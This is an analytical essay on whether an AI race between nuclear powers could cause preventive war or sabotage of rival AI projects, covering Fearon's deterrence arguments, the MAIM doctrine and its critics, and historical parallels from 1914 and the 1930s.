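An attacker might instead hack the systems that carry launch orders. Fearon expects the disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The defender could disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protect messages with printed tables of random codes.

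Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys can overwhelm tracking systems. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country ahead of time, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or send underwater drones toward its ports.

He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. He compares conflict between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few weapons. A weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. For example, Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than any other government cares about removing him.

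A nuclear state that fell behind in AI could still bid in this way, so it would have less to fear from its decline. Attacking a nuclear-armed leader would also remain extremely dangerous. Fearon therefore thinks the possibility that a rival might get AGI first does not by itself justify preventive attacks or an intensive arms race. He thinks states could still fight over something they both care about intensely, such as Taiwan, but he worries more about AI helping terrorists and small groups obtain biological or chemical weapons.

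### Coercion, unarmed states and unknown capabilities

Fearon makes a strong case that AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another, but he is less convincing about coercion. He argues that AGI would give a state only limited leverage over a nuclear rival, because the rival could resist threats by raising the risk of nuclear war when the stakes were high enough. Yet the rival could still lose many disputes over trade, shipping or cyberattacks that were each too small to justify that risk. A state that falls behind in AI could fear such pressure, much as the United States feared Iraq's leverage over oil in 1990.

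Even an imperfect defence could change who wins the auction. If a state would gain 10 by winning a dispute and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, it should accept a risk of war of up to about 1%. If better defences cut the expected loss to 500, it could accept about 2%, and would outbid an opponent willing to risk only 1.5%. Fearon accepts that AI might make a first strike somewhat more effective, but he expects the threatened state to respond by dispersing or concealing its weapons. Those measures take time, so a fast shift could leave a dangerous period before they were ready. Fearon acknowledges that the arms race to restore a deterrent could be dangerous too.

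Fearon recognizes that the argument does not apply to states without nuclear weapons. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and AI could give similar gains to the first army that uses it well. Fearon guesses that better targeting would generally favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. Still, an early user could gain a temporary advantage.

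This gap matters more in a multipolar world. Japan, South Korea and Germany, for example, could try to become AI powers but have no nuclear weapons of their own. Such a state could do little to stop a nuclear-armed leader, and a nuclear-armed rival might attack it to stop its rise, facing nuclear retaliation only if an ally stepped in. Seeking nuclear weapons for protection would give its rivals another reason to attack.

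The hardest objection to answer is that AGI might have abilities nobody can yet describe. Fearon calls this kind of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if we may assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

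Fearon tries to set some limits on what AGI could do. He argues that it cannot break physical laws or foresee events that depend on vast amounts of hidden information, and that people would still have to build factories and train armies to use its ideas. But he admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that anyone can set such limits. They suggest that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it does not show how likely the danger is. A government would have poor reason to attack a nuclear-armed rival over a remote possibility of losing its own deterrent, since the attack could bring the destruction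 it was meant to prevent. The government would need evidence that the danger was likely and close.

### What leaders would have to believe

Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right, because they would act on what they believed about AI. Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is actually approaching. A government may have little control over these expectations, because companies have strong reasons to promise dramatic results to attract investment. Mueller advises a state that is ahead not to exaggerate AGI's military value when its rival already feels insecure.

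Mueller does not think fear alone would cause a war. Leaders would also have to decide that attacking was worth the risk, and they usually avoid large risks when they recognize them. He assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s and would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armies. METR's findings cast some doubt on the first assumption. They have less bearing on the second, because a laboratory can speed up its research without armies adopting AI any faster.

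Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers. Keeping leaders ignorant about powerful AI seems wrong, but convincing them of its power may make them more willing to attack a rival. Advisers could reduce this problem by explaining the obstacles to using AI in war as carefully as they explain its potential.

It is also unclear whether faster progress would be more dangerous. Burdette and Demelash think the expectation of rapid change strengthens the motive to attack. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a long, murky period before AGI would be worse, because governments would misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. She would prefer quick progress that rivals can observe. The answer depends partly on whether rivals can track test results, computing use and other signs of progress, as Kreps assumes. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at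 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A foreign government would probably know even less.

Rendall and colleagues think that without concrete evidence of superintelligence, leaders are likely to dismiss the danger as science fiction. It is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, especially if the attack might not end the rival's programme. This complacency could leave leaders unprepared for AI that escapes human control, but it would make preventive war less likely.

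Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could change that. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might then risk nuclear war to keep its rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. John F. Kennedy blockaded Cuba and prepared for air strikes to make the Soviet Union withdraw its nuclear missiles. He did not attack the missiles, so the crisis is a better example of Fearon's auction than of preventive war. But it does show that leaders will accept a serious risk of nuclear war over a threatening change in a rival's position, even when they still have a powerful deterrent.

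The crisis may also have been easier to settle than one over AI would be. American aircraft photographed the missiles when they arrived and again when they left. A state that demanded a halt to a rival's intelligence explosion could not check compliance as easily. It might also struggle to tell whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR produced estimates that ranged from a slight acceleration to nearly triple the old pace.

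An AI race could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. In such a crisis, even unfounded fears of a disarming strike could make leaders quicker to attack.

Mueller expects wars between great powers to remain the easiest attacks to deter, because the harm they would do is so obvious. Smaller attacks are harder to deter, especially if the attacker expects to stay hidden. A leader who would never risk a nuclear war over a small chance of being overtaken might still order a cyberattack.

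## Sabotage of rival AI projects as threat and as policy

Sabotage suits a government that fears both falling behind in AI and going to war. It takes few resources, and the victim may never prove who did it. Some strategists argue that states should threaten sabotage to stop one another from racing for dominance.

### Why sabotage is likelier than open war

Suppose a government values a delay to its rival's AI project at 10, puts the losses from a war at 1,000, and expects sabotage to succeed half the time. The expected gain from sabotage is then 5, so sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that it leads to war is below 0.5%.

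Secrecy makes this strict limit easier to meet. If the victim has a one in five chance of identifying the saboteur, and a one in fifty chance of then going to war, the risk of war is 0.4%, which is low enough to make the operation worth trying. A missile strike on the same target would certainly be traced to the attacker. Even if the victim were no more likely to respond to it with war, the risk would be 2%, four times the limit.

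Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, adds that low cost alone can encourage an attack. Conventional war is expensive, so leaders usually avoid it when they are unlikely to succeed, but they have little reason not to try an attack that costs almost nothing, even if it will probably fail. He also points out that operations small enough to hide may do less damage. Habit also makes sabotage more likely, since intelligence agencies and military cyber units already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

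### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this temptation. Dan Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

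The case for sabotage as a deterrent starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state. If that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and try to disable it before it was finished. They would be able to do so because the most advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, fragile supply chains and laboratories with lax security. A state that understood this would not make a bid for dominance.

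Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as the default condition, which needs no treaty to bring it about. They describe a ladder of possible responses that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop before the next.

A state might try to protect its data centres from sabotage by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and divert money from chips. Cooling so many chips underground and replacing them with newer ones would also be difficult.

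Under MAIM each side threatens to attack first, whereas under MAD each threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the saboteur would act before its rival was ready to strike anyone, so the attack would be preventive rather than preemptive.

The same writers also recommend MAIM as a policy, and they propose several measures to make it more stable:

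- Governments would discuss which AI projects they consider intolerable and make clear how they would escalate.
- They would build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They would avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals took it for a preparation to break away.
- They would accept inspections that could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

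Governments would thus have to deliberately leave some of their most valuable technology open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja present this as a way to get through some dangerous years until states can set up verifiable deterrence.

### Hidden progress and mistaken attacks

A government must recognize a rival's bid for dominance before it can sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why this would be difficult. The things that are easiest to count, such as chips and data centres, may not reveal advances in algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing than they expected. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Finally, spying can cause a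 crisis, because an agent who can observe a rival's project can often steal from it.

Arnold describes two kinds of mistake American analysts might make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, or they might miss a new kind of model altogether and respond too late. States would make both mistakes more likely by hiding their progress or publishing false information about it.

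Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain in *Known Unknowns* (2014) why secrecy matters so much. They treat a shift in power as a choice, whereas in the simple bargaining model it happens whether or not anyone wants it to. A state decides whether to build up its strength, knowing that a rival may attack if it does. If the rival can see everything, there should be no war, because the state won't begin a build-up dangerous enough to justify an attack, and the rival will tolerate a less dangerous one.

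A state may be tempted to build in secret when its rival cannot see clearly what it is doing. The rival knows this, so it cannot trust appearances and will sometimes attack a state that has built nothing. Debs and Monteiro apply this argument to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

Even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose ten of 100 large AI projects are real bids, and analysts recognize nine of them but also raise an alarm over a fifth of the harmless projects. Of their 27 alarms, 18 will be false. If delaying a harmless project is worth nothing, the highest risk of war that the saboteur should accept falls from 0.5% to about 0.17%.

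Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but reply that it does so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections that they would otherwise put off. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is an attempt to make a hidden build-up visible.

But the threat has to work before the inspections exist, as David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Under MAIM, a state needs a credible threat to secure inspections, but it cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see. Abecassis thinks it might have to threaten assets unconnected with dangerous AI instead, which he regards as close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create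 the problem, but they have not shown that MAIM would solve it in time.

### Where the red line would be

In nuclear deterrence, a missile launch is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no comparable trigger, because a state could expand its computing capacity and training runs gradually, and no single step would seem to justify an attack.

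Hendrycks and Khoja propose a line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely on their own, as distinct from assisting people with it. Abecassis objects that this line would come very late, because the step from an acceptable research tool to a dangerous one may be short. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. If a recursion took days or weeks, rivals might have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier line with a wider margin.

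They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Oscar Delaney, reviewing the debate for IAPS, gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and this uncertainty makes it more cautious.

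Ambiguity is less useful when nobody can tell how near the line is. A government knows whether its aircraft have entered foreign airspace, and everyone would notice a national blackout, but even METR's estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic varied widely. If AI takes over research task by task, a company might pass from assisted to fully autonomous research without knowing exactly when. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a government could use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. That could work only if the rival knew who had done it and why, and the saboteur would then lose the protection of secrecy.

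### How much delay sabotage buys

Sabotage may also fail to delay a project for long. Abecassis points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. They can also switch off machines to stop an attack from spreading. He concludes that sabotage would slow a rival's progress but not stop it.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop racing voluntarily, because it loses its AI project either way. It might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

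Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money and effort on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it is a weaker claim than that the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking AI dominance at all.

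Attacks on nuclear programmes offer the closest historical evidence. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked other countries' nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when its government was highly autocratic, and when the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The first and third conditions apply to the United States and China, which fought each other in Korea and have divergent interests.

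On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret nuclear programme. Dan Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), cites an estimate that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make a nuclear weapon and that the attack prompted a determined effort to build one. Israel was more successful in Syria, where it destroyed a reactor in September 2007. It did not publicly acknowledge the attack for more than ten years, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt.

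Cyber sabotage had a smaller effect. Stuxnet, a malicious program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. Abecassis puts this at 11% of those it could have affected. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen of the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal on two of the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the whereabouts of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. On 28 February 2026 the United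 States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

The effects of these attacks ranged from a delay of a few months to a permanent end, and at least one attack strengthened the programme it was meant to stop. A delay of a year would probably matter more in AI, where the leading countries are only months apart. But if each act of sabotage gains only a few months, a state has to keep repeating it, and ten operations that each carry a 0.4% risk of war carry a combined risk of nearly 4%. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their enemies bombed them, so their cases are weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond.

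### Data centres in the 2026 Iran war

The first air strikes on data centres came within a day of the start of the 2026 Iran war. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on Saturday 28 February, and that Iran answered with drones and missiles against several Gulf states. On Sunday 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it.

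The strikes disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Iran's Fars news agency said the attackers chose the Bahrain site to establish its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses AWS, but outsiders have not established whether the strikes affected the military's computing.

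Much of the damage lasted. In September, AWS said it could not restore one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, and its Bahrain operation was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Yet most customers had resumed work by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions.

Iran was retaliating for an attack, not trying to slow a rival's AI research, so the strikes were not an example of MAIM. But they confirm that a country with relatively cheap weapons can put large data centres out of action for months. They also show how much backups help. A bank can move its records to another country far more easily than a laboratory can replace a huge training cluster, but the laboratory could still keep copies of its models elsewhere and resume when it found enough chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients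 to abandon Middle East data centers*, the Emirates, one of the victims, are now considering underground data centres, despite the costs that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

### Whether sabotage would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney argue that the target of sabotage could deter the saboteur. In 2018 the American government declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering an attack on an American AI project would have to weigh the risk of American domination against that of nuclear war, and they might prefer to risk domination.

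This objection is stronger than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. They use the same American threat to show that vague warnings can deter, but if that threat protects the power grid, it should also give data centres some protection. They reply that MAIM, unlike MAD, does not depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack, because the project is ruined whoever did it. That is true of the damage, but the saboteur still has to worry about what the victim will do next, and so does everyone else if the victim blames the wrong country.

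Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Under MAIM, striking first would be the normal way to enforce the rules. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

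Hendrycks and Khoja blame the race for this danger. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it saw no hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A graduated set of smaller responses would at least give it options to try before war. They are right that abandoning the doctrine would not remove the motive to attack. But adopting it could make attacks more acceptable, and they themselves expect international norms to shift that way.

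The risk of war that leaders would accept depends on what they think sabotage would prevent. In the earlier example, a delay was worth 10 and the saboteur could accept a 0.5% risk of war. If leaders thought they were preventing their own subjugation and valued success at 500, they could accept a 25% risk. The threat of sabotage would then be highly credible and extremely dangerous. Leaders who shared Fearon's doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent would value success much less. If there were several rivals, each might also leave it to another to take the risk.

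Delaney tries to estimate the probability of the whole argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgments, and the steps are not really independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

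### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI projects into three strategies. The first is denial, or making an attack unlikely to succeed. A state can defend, conceal or strengthen its facilities, or keep spares. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. But protecting a data centre gives a state little new power to attack, so it need not frighten a rival as much as new missiles would.

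Deterrence by punishment means threatening to make an attacker suffer. The United States and China already have the forces to do this, so it may cost less than protecting every target. But threatening the attacker's own AI sector might not deter a state that is losing the race, because it could happily accept damage on both sides. Larger threats are harder to believe when the original attack was small, and no threat works well against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Mueller therefore considers better methods of tracing attacks clearly worth having.

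Reassurance means making peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an example of a state going to war because it found the alternative intolerable. A leading state could share technology, allow more transparency or even leave its own AI projects vulnerable, as MAIM requires. But it cannot protect its projects as fully as possible while also leaving them exposed to calm its rivals, and its promises may not outlast its current leaders.

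Mazarr would combine reassurance with denial. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps pace in AI, improves its intelligence about the other, and disperses and protects its own systems. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the American AI sector resilient enough to discourage attack, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

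A promise not to attack has the same commitment problem as a rising state's promise to behave well, and Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on it. Resilience does not require trust, but it would protect a real bid for dominance as well as harmless research, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to limit it. Mazarr is less worried because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could seize control. If he is right, states would give up little by renouncing sabotage. If AI research accelerated so sharply that a lead of months became decisive, the trailing state would have much more reason to break its promise, and it might strike early to avoid facing the leader's completed defences.

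## How alliances turned a local war into a general one

Fear of decline may explain why some German leaders were willing to fight Russia in 1914, but not how a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia came to involve the other great powers. The alliance treaties usually cited as the cause cannot explain this alone, because the same alliances had not turned the Balkan crises of 1909 and 1912 into general wars.

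### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that balancing can fail in two opposite ways when there are three or more great powers. One is chain-ganging, in which allies of roughly equal strength depend on one another so much that none can safely let another lose. If Austria-Hungary had collapsed, Germany would have been alone in the middle of Europe, and if Germany had beaten France, Russia would have been much less safe. A reckless ally has little reason to hold back when its partner threatens to stand aside, because it knows that the partner would suffer badly by doing so.

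The other failure is buck-passing, in which each state waits for another to act and an aggressor can defeat its opponents one at a time. In 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of Germany that the peace settlement had demilitarized. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead against Germany. Some leaders in both countries later hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would exhaust each other.

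Waltz claimed that neither failure arises between exactly two great powers. A superpower does not need small allies to survive, so it can let them lose. It also cannot pass the buck, because no small ally could stop the other superpower alone. Waltz added that superpowers tend to overreact to distant threats for this reason. This seems to conflict with letting small allies lose, but Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* that the tension is easy to resolve, because a superpower that can survive the loss of any small ally should limit what it spends on defending one. They blame the costly interventions of the Cold War on domestic politics and bad ideas.

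Small allies may still be able to draw a large one into war. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* describes Donald Trump's decision to intervene against Iran as a result of chain-ganging. That stretches the term, because the United States would have survived the defeat of any ally in the region. If an ally did pull it in, it was not for the reason Waltz gave, that a state must fight when its own survival depends on its ally's.

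### Why states choose one or the other

A theory that predicts either of two opposite errors is little help to a government deciding which one to avoid. Christensen and Snyder argue that which error governments make depends on whether their leaders believe attacking or defending is easier.

Suppose a state would lose 30 units by going to war and 50 if its ally were defeated. If attack is easy, an ally fighting alone might have a 90% chance of defeat. The state would then lose 45 on average by standing aside, so it does better to fight, provided that its help would save the ally. If defence is strong and the ally has only a 30% chance of defeat, the state would lose 15 on average by standing aside, so it can leave the ally to fight alone. A superpower that would lose only 5 from the ally's defeat stays out in both cases.

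Leaders also promise support in advance and commit their full strength at once when they expect a war to be decided quickly, because late help would be useless. If they expect a long war, they can wait while the others wear each other down.

Christensen and Snyder call the beliefs about warfare held before both world wars "almost exactly wrong". In 1914 most soldiers and politicians expected quick victories, but the western front settled into years of trench warfare. In the late 1930s they expected another slow war, but Germany conquered France in about six weeks.

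Part of the explanation is that people learned from the last major war. European wars before 1914 had often been short and decisive, while people in the 1930s remembered the trenches. Generals also had more freedom from civilian supervision before 1914, and they favoured attack, which the French commander Joseph Joffre later called a "cult of the offensive". By the 1930s civilians had more control, and some wanted a reason to keep out of a land war. The British military writer Basil Liddell Hart first decided that Britain should send few troops to the Continent, and only later developed the ideas about defence against tanks that made this look safe.

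### Germany and Austria-Hungary

Germany and Austria-Hungary formed a defensive alliance in 1879. Zagare (2009) recounts in *After Sarajevo* that the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, wanted among other things to keep Austria-Hungary from joining Russia or France. In 1887 he added a secret treaty with Russia, promising that Germany would stay neutral if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia. Bismarck's successors let this treaty lapse in 1890. Russia had allied with France by 1894, and Britain had settled its main disputes with both by 1907. This left Germany with only one reliable partner among the great powers, Austria-Hungary, which was weak.

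Germany planned to attack France first, which made it more dependent on Austria-Hungary's army to help hold off Russia. The plan also meant that a war in the Balkans would spread to western Europe as soon as Germany joined.

Even so, Germany could restrain its ally. When it refused to back Austria-Hungary in crises in 1912 and 1913, Austria-Hungary gave up its plans to push Serbia hard. Germany acted differently in July 1914, and that change needs explaining.

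Zagare analyses the decision as a game between the two allies. Austria-Hungary first chooses whether to give way or hold firm against Serbia. If it holds firm, Germany chooses whether to support it. If Germany refuses, Austria-Hungary must back down and may then look for a new ally. Neither government is sure what the other will do.

Suppose giving way at once is worth 3 to Austria-Hungary, war with German support is worth 5, and losing that support halfway is worth 0. Austria-Hungary should then hold firm only if it thinks German support is more than 60% likely. After two refusals it had reason to doubt this, so it sent Count Hoyos to Berlin to ask. Germany should agree only if it thinks it would probably lose its ally by refusing, and would rather fight than let that happen. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared that Austria-Hungary would leave the alliance or cease to be a great power.

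Zagare thinks Austria-Hungary would probably have moderated its policy if Germany had refused support a third time. Austria-Hungary had backed down before, Emperor Franz Joseph favoured a peaceful solution, and Berchtold did not seem firmly committed to acting alone. These facts count heavily against the idea that Germany had no choice. They are better evidence than the game itself, because Zagare chose the players' preferences partly to match the situation in 1914.

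German leaders also underestimated the risk of promising to support Austria-Hungary. In 1909 Russia had accepted Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia after Germany threatened war. On 5 July 1914 the Kaiser said that Russia was "in no way prepared for war", and Bethmann Hollweg admitted afterwards that he had not expected Russia to intervene. Zagare, in *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, concludes that general war came because the German and Austro-Hungarian governments both believed Russia would stand aside. This is hard to reconcile with Copeland's view that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia.

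### France and Russia

France and Russia had also let each other down. France gave Russia very weak support over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia gave France similarly weak support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911. French leaders then came to think war with Germany was almost inevitable. They feared facing Germany alone more than being drawn into a Russian quarrel in the Balkans. Some even thought a Balkan war would be the best kind, because Russia would be certain to take part.

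In November 1912 Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army to intimidate Serbia. A review had found Russia's military stocks too low for a war, and Russian leaders wanted somebody to blame for their caution. According to the historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Christensen and Snyder quote, the Russians repeatedly tried to get Raymond Poincaré, the French prime minister, to say that France would not fight for Serbia's sake. Poincaré instead told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also". His war minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia's response was too weak.

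This was nearly the opposite of an ally trying to escape a reckless partner. Williamson (2014) likewise reports that recent research has found that the Franco-Russian alliance was more aggressive than historians once thought.

Russia's behaviour fits the theory better. As late as 1910 its general staff expected Germany to attack Russia first in a war over the Balkans, yet it resisted closer military ties with France. Soon afterwards it became almost certain that Germany would attack France first. Russia could then have waited while the two fought, and some Russians wanted to. Instead it agreed to invade Germany early, because its planners feared France would collapse within weeks and leave Germany free to turn east.

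Russia tightened its commitment after it had become less likely to be attacked first, which rules out the simpler explanation that states seek tight alliances when they expect to be the first target. Christensen and Snyder cite Soviet archival research that found France did not buy the change with railway loans, though historians have often suspected it did.

In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army was ready. Germany sent two army corps from the west to meet the attack, which may have helped France slightly. Germany also surrounded and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

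Britain, protected by the English Channel, committed itself much less in the same crisis. It sent only about four divisions at first and hoped to finish the war with the strongest army. It abandoned this approach only in 1916, when France was close to exhaustion. The contrast with Russia supports Christensen and Snyder's argument, because the less vulnerable country held back.

### Passing the buck in the 1930s

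In 1939 Stalin was in much the same position as the tsar's government before 1914. Germany was likely to attack the Soviet Union eventually but would probably fight France first, and the Soviet army needed two or three more years to prepare. Unlike the tsar's government, Stalin chose to wait. He expected France and Britain to hold out for a long time, partly because a Soviet general back from the Spanish Civil War had convinced him that massed tanks could not break through a defence. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled Stalin asking "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" when France fell.

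Hostility between communists and capitalists is another possible explanation, though republican France and tsarist Russia had formed a close alliance despite having very little in common politically.

France missed its best opportunity to fight Germany in September 1938, when Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia. Hitler would have needed most of his army to defeat 34 Czechoslovak divisions behind strong fortifications. France would have had seven times as many troops as Germany in the west, where the German defences were only 5% complete. France gave in to Hitler, then went to war over Poland a year later in a far worse position.

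| | September 1938 | September 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions available in the west | 8 | 35 |
| Bunkers on Germany's western defences | 517 | 11,283 |
| British position | No help offered | Poland guaranteed, army growing |

Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to Britain's change of policy. French leaders thought they would lose a long war alone but could hold out with British help, so they were willing to fight once they expected that help.

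But some of their talk about the strength of defence was an excuse. In 1938 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would mean "a modernized Somme", a reference to the terrible battle of 1916, but he told the British prime minister that a joint attack would surely succeed. If leaders adjust their military estimates to suit a policy they already want, those estimates cannot fully explain the policy. Christensen and Snyder accept this but think the French also sincerely believed that they and the British could stop Germany, as they had in 1914.

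Confidence in defence sometimes helps keep the peace. In the late 1880s each of Germany's possible opponents looked too strong to conquer, so Germany attacked none of them. But in the 1930s the countries that wanted peace had more faith in defence than Hitler did, so they stayed behind their fortifications while he attacked their neighbours. By 1941, territory outside Germany's 1937 borders supplied 40% of its steel. Christensen and Snyder suggest that several nuclear powers might behave more like the states of the 1880s, unless some had arsenals too small or vulnerable to protect them without allies.

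### Whether allies dragged one another in

Tierney (2011) argues in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that chain-ganging did not cause war in 1914. Tierney draws on research showing that allies often restrain one another. Pressman (2002) also finds in a doctoral thesis, *Leashes or lemmings?*, that allies try to stop each other's military plans and sometimes succeed.

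The German case supports Tierney. Germany had restrained Austria-Hungary twice in the two years before July 1914. Its treaty obliged it to help only if another power attacked without provocation, so it could have stayed out without breaking the treaty. It chose to encourage its ally instead. France, too, had been more eager than Russia in 1912.

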